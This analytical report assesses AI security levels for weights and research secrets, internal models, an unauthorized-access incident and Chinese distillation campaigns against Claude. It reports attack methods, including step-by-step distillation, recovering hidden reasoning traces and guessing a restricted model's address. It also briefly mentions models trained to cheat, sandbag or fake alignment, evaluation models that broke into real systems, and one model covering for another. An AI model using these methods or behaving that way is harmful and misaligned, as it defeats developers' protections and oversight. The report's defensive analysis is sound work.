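An OC3 attacker, such as a crime syndicate or a senior researcher willing to sell secrets, would probably fail to get this company's weights but might well get its training recipes. The insider-threat programme and other general defences that the company needs for WSL4 would also give its insights some protection. But the company would have no formal compartments, and no system to flag an employee who was collecting research from several teams.

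Before July 2026, "SL4" could only refer to weights. RAND now uses "SL" for both scales, so if a company claims "SL4" without saying what it covers, outsiders can conclude only that it claims WSL4, which both readings include. Its insight level could be anything up to ISL4.

Even a claim of "ISL4" would be incomplete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker, and they let the company choose the insights. A company could apply ISL4 to one training recipe and leave the rest of its research at ISL2. To judge its security, an outsider would need to know which insights each level covers.

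Public discussion still tends to give each company a single security level. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarizes a Financial Times story of 4 December in which two unnamed people put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale for model weights. Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Faisal gives no level for either company's algorithmic secrets. If the reported ratings are right, neither company can be above ISL3, but either could be well below it.

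### Where the experts disagreed

As with weights, the experts largely agreed about the first two levels. They also agreed that compartmentalization is essential and that insiders and spies are among the main threats.

The experts' views on physical security differed by profession. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielded facilities and protection against side channels were necessary or worth the money. Most of those with a background in intelligence thought a company could not keep out state attackers without them. These measures account for much of what distinguishes ISL4 and ISL5, so the benchmarks might have been rather different if the panel of 20 had included a few more cybersecurity specialists and a few fewer intelligence veterans.

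The other main dispute was about lost productivity. Experts on both sides mostly agreed that strict measures would reduce productivity and that strong security required them. They disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption. Security specialists have no special expertise on this question, which depends on how AI research works and how much it suffers when people can't talk freely. RAND expects the ISL5 rule against working in more than one top compartment to be particularly difficult, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, but it doesn't estimate how much the rule would slow their work.

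### What the levels leave open

The benchmarks seem to introduce defences against some cheap attacks at too high a level. A company at ISL2 should be able to withstand Dean's bribed office cleaner, but staff don't have to clear their desks and whiteboards until ISL3. Shoulder surfing costs almost nothing, but privacy filters on screens aren't required until ISL4. A company can add these measures earlier. Without the experts' scores, though, readers can't tell whether the panel thought such attacks unlikely at the lower levels or the team put the defences at the wrong level.

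The levels also lack a clear test of failure, such as Dean's limit on how much a company may leak in a month. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Dean's forecast but chose a qualitative approach. They say a system at ISL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but they don't define how much may leak before the defence has failed. This is a bigger problem for insights than for weights, because a stolen weight file must be complete enough to run, whereas a rival can learn something useful from half a recipe or from hearing that an experiment failed.

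RAND doesn't rank the measures within a level either. ISL3 alone introduces 37, and a company that can implement only half of them this year gets little help deciding which to do first. RAND's reason is that the best order depends on what the company already has in place. That is true, but an auditor or regulator would have no agreed way to compare two companies that had each completed a different half.

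RAND deliberately does not estimate the harm that a theft would do or take a position on which insights companies should protect, and this is the report's most important omission. It points out that the need for protection depends on how dangerous an insight is and how soon others would discover it anyway, and that people disagree about whether society gains or loses when general improvements in AI spread. It comes closest to valuing a secret in the story of Dr Chen, where it supposes that the invented recipe would save hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs.

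This neutrality lets people with different views about openness use the scale. It also means that RAND has not endorsed the critics' claim that secrets need as much protection as weights. RAND describes what equal protection would involve, but it also presents unequal protection as a reasonable choice in its example of a company at WSL4 and ISL2.

### Has anyone adopted the insight levels?

No developer or government is known to have adopted the ISLs. The report was less than five months old in early December 2026, so this is only weak evidence about whether they will be widely adopted. RAND thinks that many companies may already have most of the measures for ISL1 and ISL2, since these are largely good security practice, but a company can have the measures without publicly committing to a level.

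There is some evidence that protecting insights is not yet a priority of its own in the field. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which areas of AI security mattered most. Three of the team, including Brass-Gershovich and Nevo, also wrote the report on insights. None of the experts' ten highest-ranked areas is specifically about algorithmic insights, whereas the eighth is tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights. Several of the others would help protect both insights and weights, including the top-ranked area, a national strategy to deter states from stealing AI assets.

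A company that waits to see whether others adopt the scale could still start on ISL1 and ISL2 fairly quickly. But ISL4 and ISL5 require secure buildings, staff vetting and separate supply chains, which can take years to set up. RAND therefore advises companies that might one day need those levels to begin planning now.

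## Do the levels protect models used only inside the company?

RAND's 2024 levels cover models that a company uses only in-house. Two of the five settings they cover, internal use and research on large trained models, are inside the company, and copying an unreleased model's weights from a company's servers is the kind of theft they address. Some critics say the levels protect the models a company sells and neglect the ones it uses only in-house, but that criticism is wrong as stated.

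RAND left out some internal models. The research setting doesn't cover work on smaller models, and the levels exclude any model whose weights are not critical to secure. This avoids the wasteful expense of guarding every experiment against a crime syndicate. But someone has to decide which models are critical, and RAND called the assessment of large-scale risks from a model "a nascent field".

Two narrower criticisms are stronger. Developers often decide how well to protect a model after testing what it can do, and some internal models never go through those tests. The levels also concern copying a model, but an intruder may be able to do serious harm by using it on the company's own systems.

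### Kinds of internal model

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, counts as internal both models the company hasn't released and in-house versions of released models that have extra abilities, wider access to company systems or weaker safety filters.

Unreleased models can be more capable than any on sale. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk*, 2026). According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the improvement is modest and Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only internally. Models may now stay internal for longer. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep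 up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A pause on releases doesn't by itself stop a company from training new models or using them internally.

"Helpful-only" models lack built-in safeguards, so they answer requests that the public version would refuse. Safety teams use them to find out the worst a model could do. Models with their safeguards off don't always stay inside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, broke into real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors held 133 million chats with Anthropic's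 models while the biological-weapons filters were off.

Researchers also train some models, called "model organisms", to misbehave so that safety teams can study how such behaviour arises and how to detect it. These models may cheat on tasks, pretend to share their developer's aims or deliberately underperform. Other models specialise in dangerous subjects. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Cyber extra training in cybersecurity and fewer restrictions. The model is not strictly internal, because OpenAI offers it to vetted defenders, but a thief would have similar reasons to want it. Companies also fine-tune models on material such as biological data to see how dangerous malicious users could make a released model.

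Infrastructure models do a company's own work, such as AI research or monitoring other models for suspicious behaviour. Some internal models have access to the systems that train and run AI, so an intruder who took control of one could do damage without stealing anything.

### Four cases

The levels apply very differently depending on what the attacker does and which model they target.

| Case | Within the levels' goal? | Measures that help | Weak point |
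|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights of a large internal model | Yes | Central weight storage, copy-resistant interfaces, limits on outgoing data | The company may have chosen too low a level |
| Someone uses a model in place without permission | No, unless they use its outputs to copy or mimic it | Account controls, logs, query monitoring, supplier checks | No level states which unauthorised users a company should keep out |
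| A thief takes a small research model | Mostly no | General network and office security | The file is small enough to copy quickly |
| A thief takes a large variant that nobody has evaluated | Yes, if the company treats its weights as critical | The same as for any large model | The company may never assign it a level |

Small models lack the protection that size gives to large ones. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. If a company capped outgoing data so that copying a 2-terabyte file would take ten years, a thief could copy the small model in about a month.

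The loss of a small model is often harmless, because anyone can download equally capable ones. It would matter more if the company had trained the model on hazardous biological data, or had used it to test an unpublished architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights. RAND's 2026 insight levels could cover the architecture, since they protect a secret technique in any form, but they wouldn't cover the biological abilities.

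### Models that nobody evaluates

Safety frameworks usually require staff to test a model's capabilities and base its security on which thresholds it has crossed. A variant that a few researchers make for a safety experiment may go untested because nobody intends to release it. Even thorough tests of the original model don't show what the variant can do after researchers have removed its safeguards or trained it further.

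RAND anticipated this problem and suggested that companies could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models they had not yet assessed. But it offered this as a possibility for the future and left the decision to the companies. The gap therefore comes more from how developers use the levels than from the levels themselves.

OpenAI's framework nearly closes this gap for the most dangerous models. In the passage that *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes, OpenAI requires extra safety and security controls during development for models at its "Critical" capability threshold, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". The rule also applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the threshold, so it can take effect before any test. But it doesn't cover a model that is riskier than OpenAI's public ones and still falls short of Critical. The essay criticises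 OpenAI for giving little detail about what the extra controls are or when they would be in place.

Anthropic's main rule on internal models requires disclosure. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must cover an internal model in its public risk reports if the model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, either from misalignment (an AI system pursuing harmful aims of its own) or from automating research. The rule covers, at a minimum, any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the risk.

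Version 3.0 of the policy, as GovAI quotes it, covered internal models with "significant risks above and beyond" those of the public ones, and did not limit the kind of risk. The newer wording could miss a model without safeguards whose main danger is that a thief would use it to make a biological weapon. Anthropic may include such a model voluntarily, but the policy no longer clearly requires it to.

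Anthropic does more than these rules demand. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review of models before internal deployment. The February edition included an inventory of the company's models, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises as a rare public example. However, the inventory grouped models by name, and an internal variant of Claude Opus 4.6 apparently counted as Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't tell from such a list how many variants exist or how much they differ.

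Google recommends SL3 and SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research. A developer would probably use such models in-house first, so these recommendations cover some of the most important internal models. But the recommended level depends on Google finding out what a model can do, so an untested variant has no default level. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's disclosure rule don't set one either.

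### Using a model without copying it

Unlike someone who steals the model file, an intruder who uses the model on the company's own systems doesn't need the architecture or the computing power to run it, because the company is already running it. But the company can cut off the intruder's access at any time, whereas it can't get back a stolen file.

RAND's ratings counted an attack as successful only if it made progress towards stealing the model's weights. A spy who spent a year asking a model without safeguards for help with weapons, but never tried to copy it, would not have met that definition.

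Many of the measures in the benchmarks would still hinder this spy. At SL1, a company gives people only the access their jobs require and restricts account sharing. At SL2, it logs all sensitive interactions and reviews its suppliers' security. At SL3, it also blocks suspicious queries and limits how many requests each login can make. RAND also tells companies at SL3 to avoid unmonitored interactions with the model.

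Some of the strongest defences against copying a model do much less to prevent unauthorised use of it. A cap on outgoing data that would make a 2-terabyte file take ten years to steal would let out a billion tokens of text, a little over 4 gigabytes, in about a week. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, producing that text would cost the company under $5,000. Current models may cost more to run, but a large developer could easily overlook that sum. SL4's closer monitoring of logs would help if the company also applied it to ordinary use of the model.

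Anthropic's policy sets the clearest goal for preventing this kind of misuse. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry prevent even insiders with the highest access from using them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic notes that internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products. To meet the goal, companies would probably need rules on internal use, and compartmentalized access or monitoring that could constrain anyone up to the chief executive.

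This is a recommendation, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it on its own. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It has not fully achieved this yet. The problems thezvi lists from the August report include a case of unrestricted AI agents working unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

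Anthropic's binding rules used to be weaker on insiders than RAND's SL3. According to Anthropic (2026), the company changed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders, as well as insiders working for a state, from the threats it covered. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without defending against some of the insiders SL3 is supposed to stop.

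### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, outsiders used one of Anthropic's most restricted models without stealing it. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave about 40 companies access so that they could fix weaknesses in their software first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg's evidence came from an unnamed person and documents. According to The Next Web, it also included screenshots and a live demonstration.

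The group needed little skill. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group entered through a computer system for outside vendors. They then guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they knew about Anthropic's past practices from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

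None of these accounts suggests that anyone copied the weights, despite the word "leaked" in that headline. The Decoder reports that the group did harmless things such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment.

Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the incident is a more direct example of outsiders using internal models, but Anthropic has not confirmed the claim and doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. It is reasonable to worry about such a weak barrier, but Lindner had no direct evidence of Chinese access.

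The weights apparently weren't stolen, so no security level failed at its goal of preventing theft. The benchmarks are more useful here, because even SL1 calls for limiting a contractor's access to the systems the job requires. If Anthropic had enforced this rule for each model, guessing the address would not have given the group access. The group's success suggests that the vendor system checked whether users could log in, but not whether they were authorized to use this model.

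SL1 measures might therefore have been enough. However, the contractor's worker was effectively an insider, and SL3 is the lowest level at which a company claims to withstand insiders. At SL3, suppliers must also match the company's own security, and automated systems look for unusual activity. If these measures had covered the vendor's environment, they should have ended the access sooner.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers at roughly SL3. That rating is hard to reconcile with the incident unless it describes only how well developers guard their weights. The essay notes that Anthropic had adopted some measures that resemble SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing data. Neither would have stopped someone with a working login from asking the model questions.

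The incident is an imperfect test for purely internal models. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies had access to Mythos Preview. A model that a few dozen employees use on the company's own network should be easier to protect.

### A floor near SL4 for riskier models

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", under which a company would protect its riskier internal models better than its public ones. The company would list all its internal models, and an automated process would then flag those that need a full evaluation and risk assessment. Assessors would consider what a thief could do with the model, what harm an intruder could cause by compromising it, and what might happen if the model acted against the company. They would also look at which company systems the model can reach and how it differs from the model it came from.

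Any internal model that posed more risk than the company's leading public model would get protection against OC4 attackers, which means roughly SL4. Companies would commit to this jointly in their safety frameworks, with technical and financial help from the US government.

The inventory and triage are the strongest part of the proposal, because they would identify models that currently go untested. If a company used AI for the triage, as the essay suggests it might, it would have to guard against one model covering up for another. The stricter standard could also be easier to apply to internal models. RAND points out that developers can only partly isolate public models, because customers need constant internet access to them. A company could try SL4 on a few internal models and extend it later.

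Differential security does less for helpful-only models than it seems to, because a thief who steals the public model's weights can often remove its built-in refusals with further training. If a company protects the safeguard-free version at SL4 and the ordinary version at SL3, a capable thief will take the ordinary one. The stricter standard is more useful when the internal model has abilities that the public one lacks. It could also help against unauthorised use, since customers can't remove the safeguards from a model that runs on the company's servers.

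SL4 is also likely to conflict with the way staff work, because it would restrict how researchers use the most capable internal models, which are often the ones they most want to use every day. The essay acknowledges this and advises companies to survey their staff before designing stricter rules. Unauthorised use could remain a weak point, because OC4 comes from a scale built around weight theft. A company might meet the floor by improving its defences against copying and still leave a vendor's login open to misuse.

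### Protection against states

Some people think SL4 would not be enough once AI made AI research ten times faster. They argue that a company would then need SL5 for its weights and, soon afterwards, equally strong protection against theft of its algorithmic secrets and unauthorised use of its models. Otherwise, a foreign state could use the company's own models and computers to design weapons.

How urgently companies need state-proof security depends on what "ten times faster" means. If AI did ten times as much research work but a shortage of computing power limited the results, overall progress would speed up by less than ten times, and the need would be less urgent.

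A more basic objection is that no company could protect a file in constant use from a top-priority state operation for two years, and that none would accept the isolation needed to try. On this view, companies should put more effort into preparing for a breach. Limiting the damage is more realistic for unauthorised use than for theft, because a company that notices an intruder can still shut them out.

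## Do the levels stop rivals from training on a model's outputs?

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities while behaving much like an ordinary customer. In distillation, the rival sends the model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. The weights never leave the developer's servers, and the answers go out through a service the developer built to deliver them.

RAND's 2024 report lists distillation as an attack vector and aims to prevent "mimicry" of weights as well as theft. But the measures it recommends are weak against someone who copies a model through thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude models between May and July 2026.

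### How distillation works

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Researchers call the large model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student.

A rival first chooses prompts that exercise the abilities it wants to copy, such as fixing code or using software tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is trying to copy the ability.

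The copier then sends the prompts and saves the answers. Answers are most useful when they include a reasoning trace (the text a model writes while it works through a problem), because the copier's model can learn the steps as well as the result.

Next, the copier trains the student to predict the saved text. For a prompt x and a saved answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is large when the student gives a low probability to the tokens the teacher wrote. With enough examples, the student starts to answer new prompts much as the teacher would. The copier can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way.

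Finally, the copier tests the student on unfamiliar problems to see which abilities have carried over, and collects more answers where the student is still weak. This cycle can be fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### What RAND recommends

According to the short entry on distillation in RAND's appendix, an attacker can reproduce a model's behavior by querying it repeatedly, which avoids the difficulty of accessing its many weights. The entry also mentions that student models can learn from "explanation traces". Its examples are a Microsoft tool for testing the security of AI systems and an academic study that copied models offered as online services.

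Most of the relevant measures start at SL3. The company monitors queries, blocks those that look like distillation, including unusual volumes of them, and suspends accounts that make severe attempts. RAND also tells companies to combine the activity of all users so that they can spot the start of an attack spread across many fake accounts. Critics who say that RAND overlooked distillation, or assumed that it would come from a single account, are therefore mistaken.

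SL3 also limits how fast each login can obtain answers, but RAND chose this limit to protect the weights. It reasons that even at 100 tokens per second, an attacker would probably need months to extract them all. Distillation requires far less data. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one per account every 100 seconds. At that rate, answers could have averaged 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) without any account exceeding 100 tokens per second.

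At SL4, the company also makes small random changes to the model's outputs, for instance by adding noise to the probabilities it reports for each token. This should hinder attacks that depend on exact numbers, such as those that try to calculate the model's weights. It should do less to stop a rival from training on the outputs, because the rival mainly needs good text, and answers that satisfy paying customers are usually good enough for training. RAND warned that its AI-specific measures were less reliable than most of the others and expected them to change quickly.

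Even the strictest protections for weights do nothing to stop rivals from training on a model's outputs. At SL5, a company may keep its weights in sealed hardware that can run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND notes that this hardware does not prevent abuse of legitimate APIs, and refers readers to its measures on interfaces and model resilience. But RAND excludes misuse of legitimate APIs in its chapter on scope, and gives only the general reason that AI security is too large a subject for one report and that weights are a critical part of it.

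The exclusion makes sense for a customer who uses a chatbot to write malware, since that doesn't copy the model. Distillation is harder to classify, because it copies a model by misusing its API. RAND gives companies some measures against distillation but no way to tell whether those measures have worked.

### The campaigns that developers report

OpenAI began raising the problem privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and hid their access behind third-party routers. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports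 that Google was warning about model cloning at the same time. In testimony to Congress that April, Mahmood named Elon Musk's company xAI as another accuser.

Anthropic gave more detail later in February, when it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

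In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million and was accusing seven Chinese companies in all.

Some of the newer methods are much harder to recognise. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days. Because the prompts came from customers doing real work, they would have lacked the repetitive pattern that reveals an ordinary distillation campaign.

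A company can also buy its training data. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account with the developer, so the developer has no account to limit or suspend. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers purchased conversations more elusive than direct attacks.

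### The replies and the strength of the evidence

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's counts largely on trust. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment and account patterns, and request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It says industry partners confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic also has a commercial interest and has long supported export controls on chips, and it says distillation makes those controls more necessary.

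In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backed the developers' account in a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation. They named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu), called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Some of the advisory's details can't be right. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, well after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later models, but the error is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's other details.

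Martindale reports that China's government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Alibaba did not respond when the state-run Global Times asked about the June accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who says that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but complains of false identities, stolen payment cards and breach of its terms, which Tian's defence doesn't address. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the wider dispute as one over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

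Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). This supports the general accusation, though it can't confirm Anthropic's figures for particular companies.

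### What a campaign costs

Anthropic doesn't give the length of the exchanges it counted, so any estimate of their cost has to assume one. The table uses assumed values of 2,000 tokens per answer and $25 per million output tokens, roughly what Anthropic has charged for recent Opus models. It leaves out the cost of the prompts, which can be large in coding work.

| Company | Period | Exchanges, more than | Estimated cost of the answers |
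|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | $7,500 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | $170,000 |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | $650,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | $20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | $7.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | $1.2 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | $170,000 |
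| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | $610,000 |

For Alibaba, 151 million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 302 billion tokens, which cost about $7.6 million at this price. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs half a cent per thousand tokens, and at that rate the same answers would cost $1.5 million. Both totals would rise in proportion to the length of the answers.

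The companies may have paid considerably less. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Anthropic says proxy services often use stolen cards and stolen API keys, in which case someone else pays.

Even at full price, six of the eight campaigns would fit within the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 attacker, and DeepSeek's first would fit within the $10,000 budget of OC2. The copier also has to pay to train the student model, but the answers Alibaba collected would have cost only about a tenth of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4.

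### How much of the model a rival gets

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reports that training a smaller model on R1's outputs, known as distillation, worked much better than repeating R1's kind of training on the smaller model. The company trained Qwen, a freely available 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The distilled model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead gave the same Qwen model extensive reinforcement learning, the model solved only 47 percent.

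DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, which a rival usually can't, and mathematics is only one skill. But most of the campaigns in the table involved far more than 800,000 exchanges. Anthropic says its own research also found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it gives no figures.

The experiment also bears on the argument that the skills a model gains from reinforcement learning are the part most exposed to copying. Developers first train a base model on vast amounts of text, which gives it broad knowledge, and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems and carrying out tasks. A rival would need an enormous number of answers to recover everything a base model knows. A rival that already has a good base model may need far fewer to pick up the problem-solving habits that reinforcement learning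 produced. Distillation would then let it skip much of the most expensive trial and error.

How much a company loses when rivals train on its model's outputs depends on where future progress comes from. If most of it comes from reinforcement learning, a company could prevent any theft of its weights and still lose much of its advantage. If it comes mainly from larger base models, a rival that trains a weaker base model on those outputs will end up with a much less capable model than the original. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, and the answer may change between generations of models.

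In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage argues that the effect of distillation is sometimes overstated and that weights are still worth protecting. He had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek distilled R1 from OpenAI's o1, and he notes that R1 was weaker than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. An attacker will still want the weights when the base model matters a great deal. This is a good reply to the claim that distillation makes weight security pointless, but it is less reassuring for a company whose rivals are satisfied with a slightly worse model at a much lower price.

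Distillation may also spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain skills relevant to biological weapons or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning improves those skills too. The distilled model also lacks the safeguards around the original. A rival could therefore use a developer's outputs to build a dangerous model even if the developer blocks every dangerous question.

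Recent delays to Chinese AI models are weak evidence of how much their developers depend on distillation, because the US government was restricting Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres while OpenAI and Anthropic were tightening their blocks on distillation. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, late November 2026) reported that the tighter blocks were helping to delay models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) says Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all its overseas computing.

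### Defences and their cost to honest customers

Anthropic's first defence is to find groups of related accounts and trace them to a company, since banning accounts one at a time achieves little. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Developers also try to hide the reasoning traces. Claude returns a coded reference that Anthropic's servers use to look up its raw reasoning if the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning text. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests to see which would reveal the reasoning, then ran a larger campaign with the few that worked.

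Anthropic responded by having Claude summarise its reasoning. From Claude Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions or messages that come before that reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) adds that Anthropic has strengthened the isolation between its models. These measures make copying harder, but the summaries also make it harder for honest developers to find out why a model went wrong, and their software may stop working if it shortens or corrects earlier parts of a conversation.

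Identity checks can also burden legitimate users. Anthropic can require users to verify who they are if it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. Someone who uses Claude through a foreign connection for an innocent reason may have to hand over personal documents. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, which an enthusiastic new customer might also do.

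Their most troubling recommendation is that a company subtly alter its answers when it suspects distillation, to make them less useful for training. If the company is wrong about an account, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing it. The advisory says Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers mostly don't, so they may be less able to notice the altered answers than the companies the measure is meant to deceive.

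There is some evidence that stronger safeguards work. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards spoiled its results. Zhipu then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which its staff thought were less protected. But the US agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. One company's safeguards also help less if a rival can get similar answers from an older model or another company's model.

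A developer can avoid most distillation by not selling a model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. But the developer then gives up most of the revenue from the model and withholds it from people who would benefit. Brundage thinks it is hard to defend against distillation without making a product less useful, and the measures developers have adopted so far support his view.

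Governments could reduce the burden on companies by punishing the copiers. According to Zhou, by mid-October 2026 the United States had not put the accused companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. In November the Commerce Department introduced a new rule as American developers tightened their own controls. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the rule and the tighter controls as combined pressure on Chinese companies.

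### What a weight-security level can say about distillation

If the levels' goals included preventing distillation, few companies that sell access to a leading model could claim a high level. A company at SL3 can probably defeat industrial spies with a budget of up to $1 million, and MiniMax appears to have collected 13 million exchanges for less. People who rate companies evidently don't apply the levels this way. The assessments reported in December put Anthropic at or just below SL3, which would be hard to justify if every successful distillation campaign counted as a failure.

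It would also be difficult to apply a pass-or-fail test to distillation. A thief generally either gets a usable copy of the weights or doesn't, whereas a distiller gets some of the model's abilities and can get more by paying for more outputs. It would be useful to know how closely a rival could match the original model and at what price, but no security level specifies either.

A company that follows the SL3 benchmark at least monitors its customers' queries for signs of copying, but one that commits only to the level's goal, as Google does, doesn't promise to. The levels are more informative about models that a company uses only internally, because a rival would have to break in or recruit an insider to collect their outputs.

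## What can leak while a model is running?

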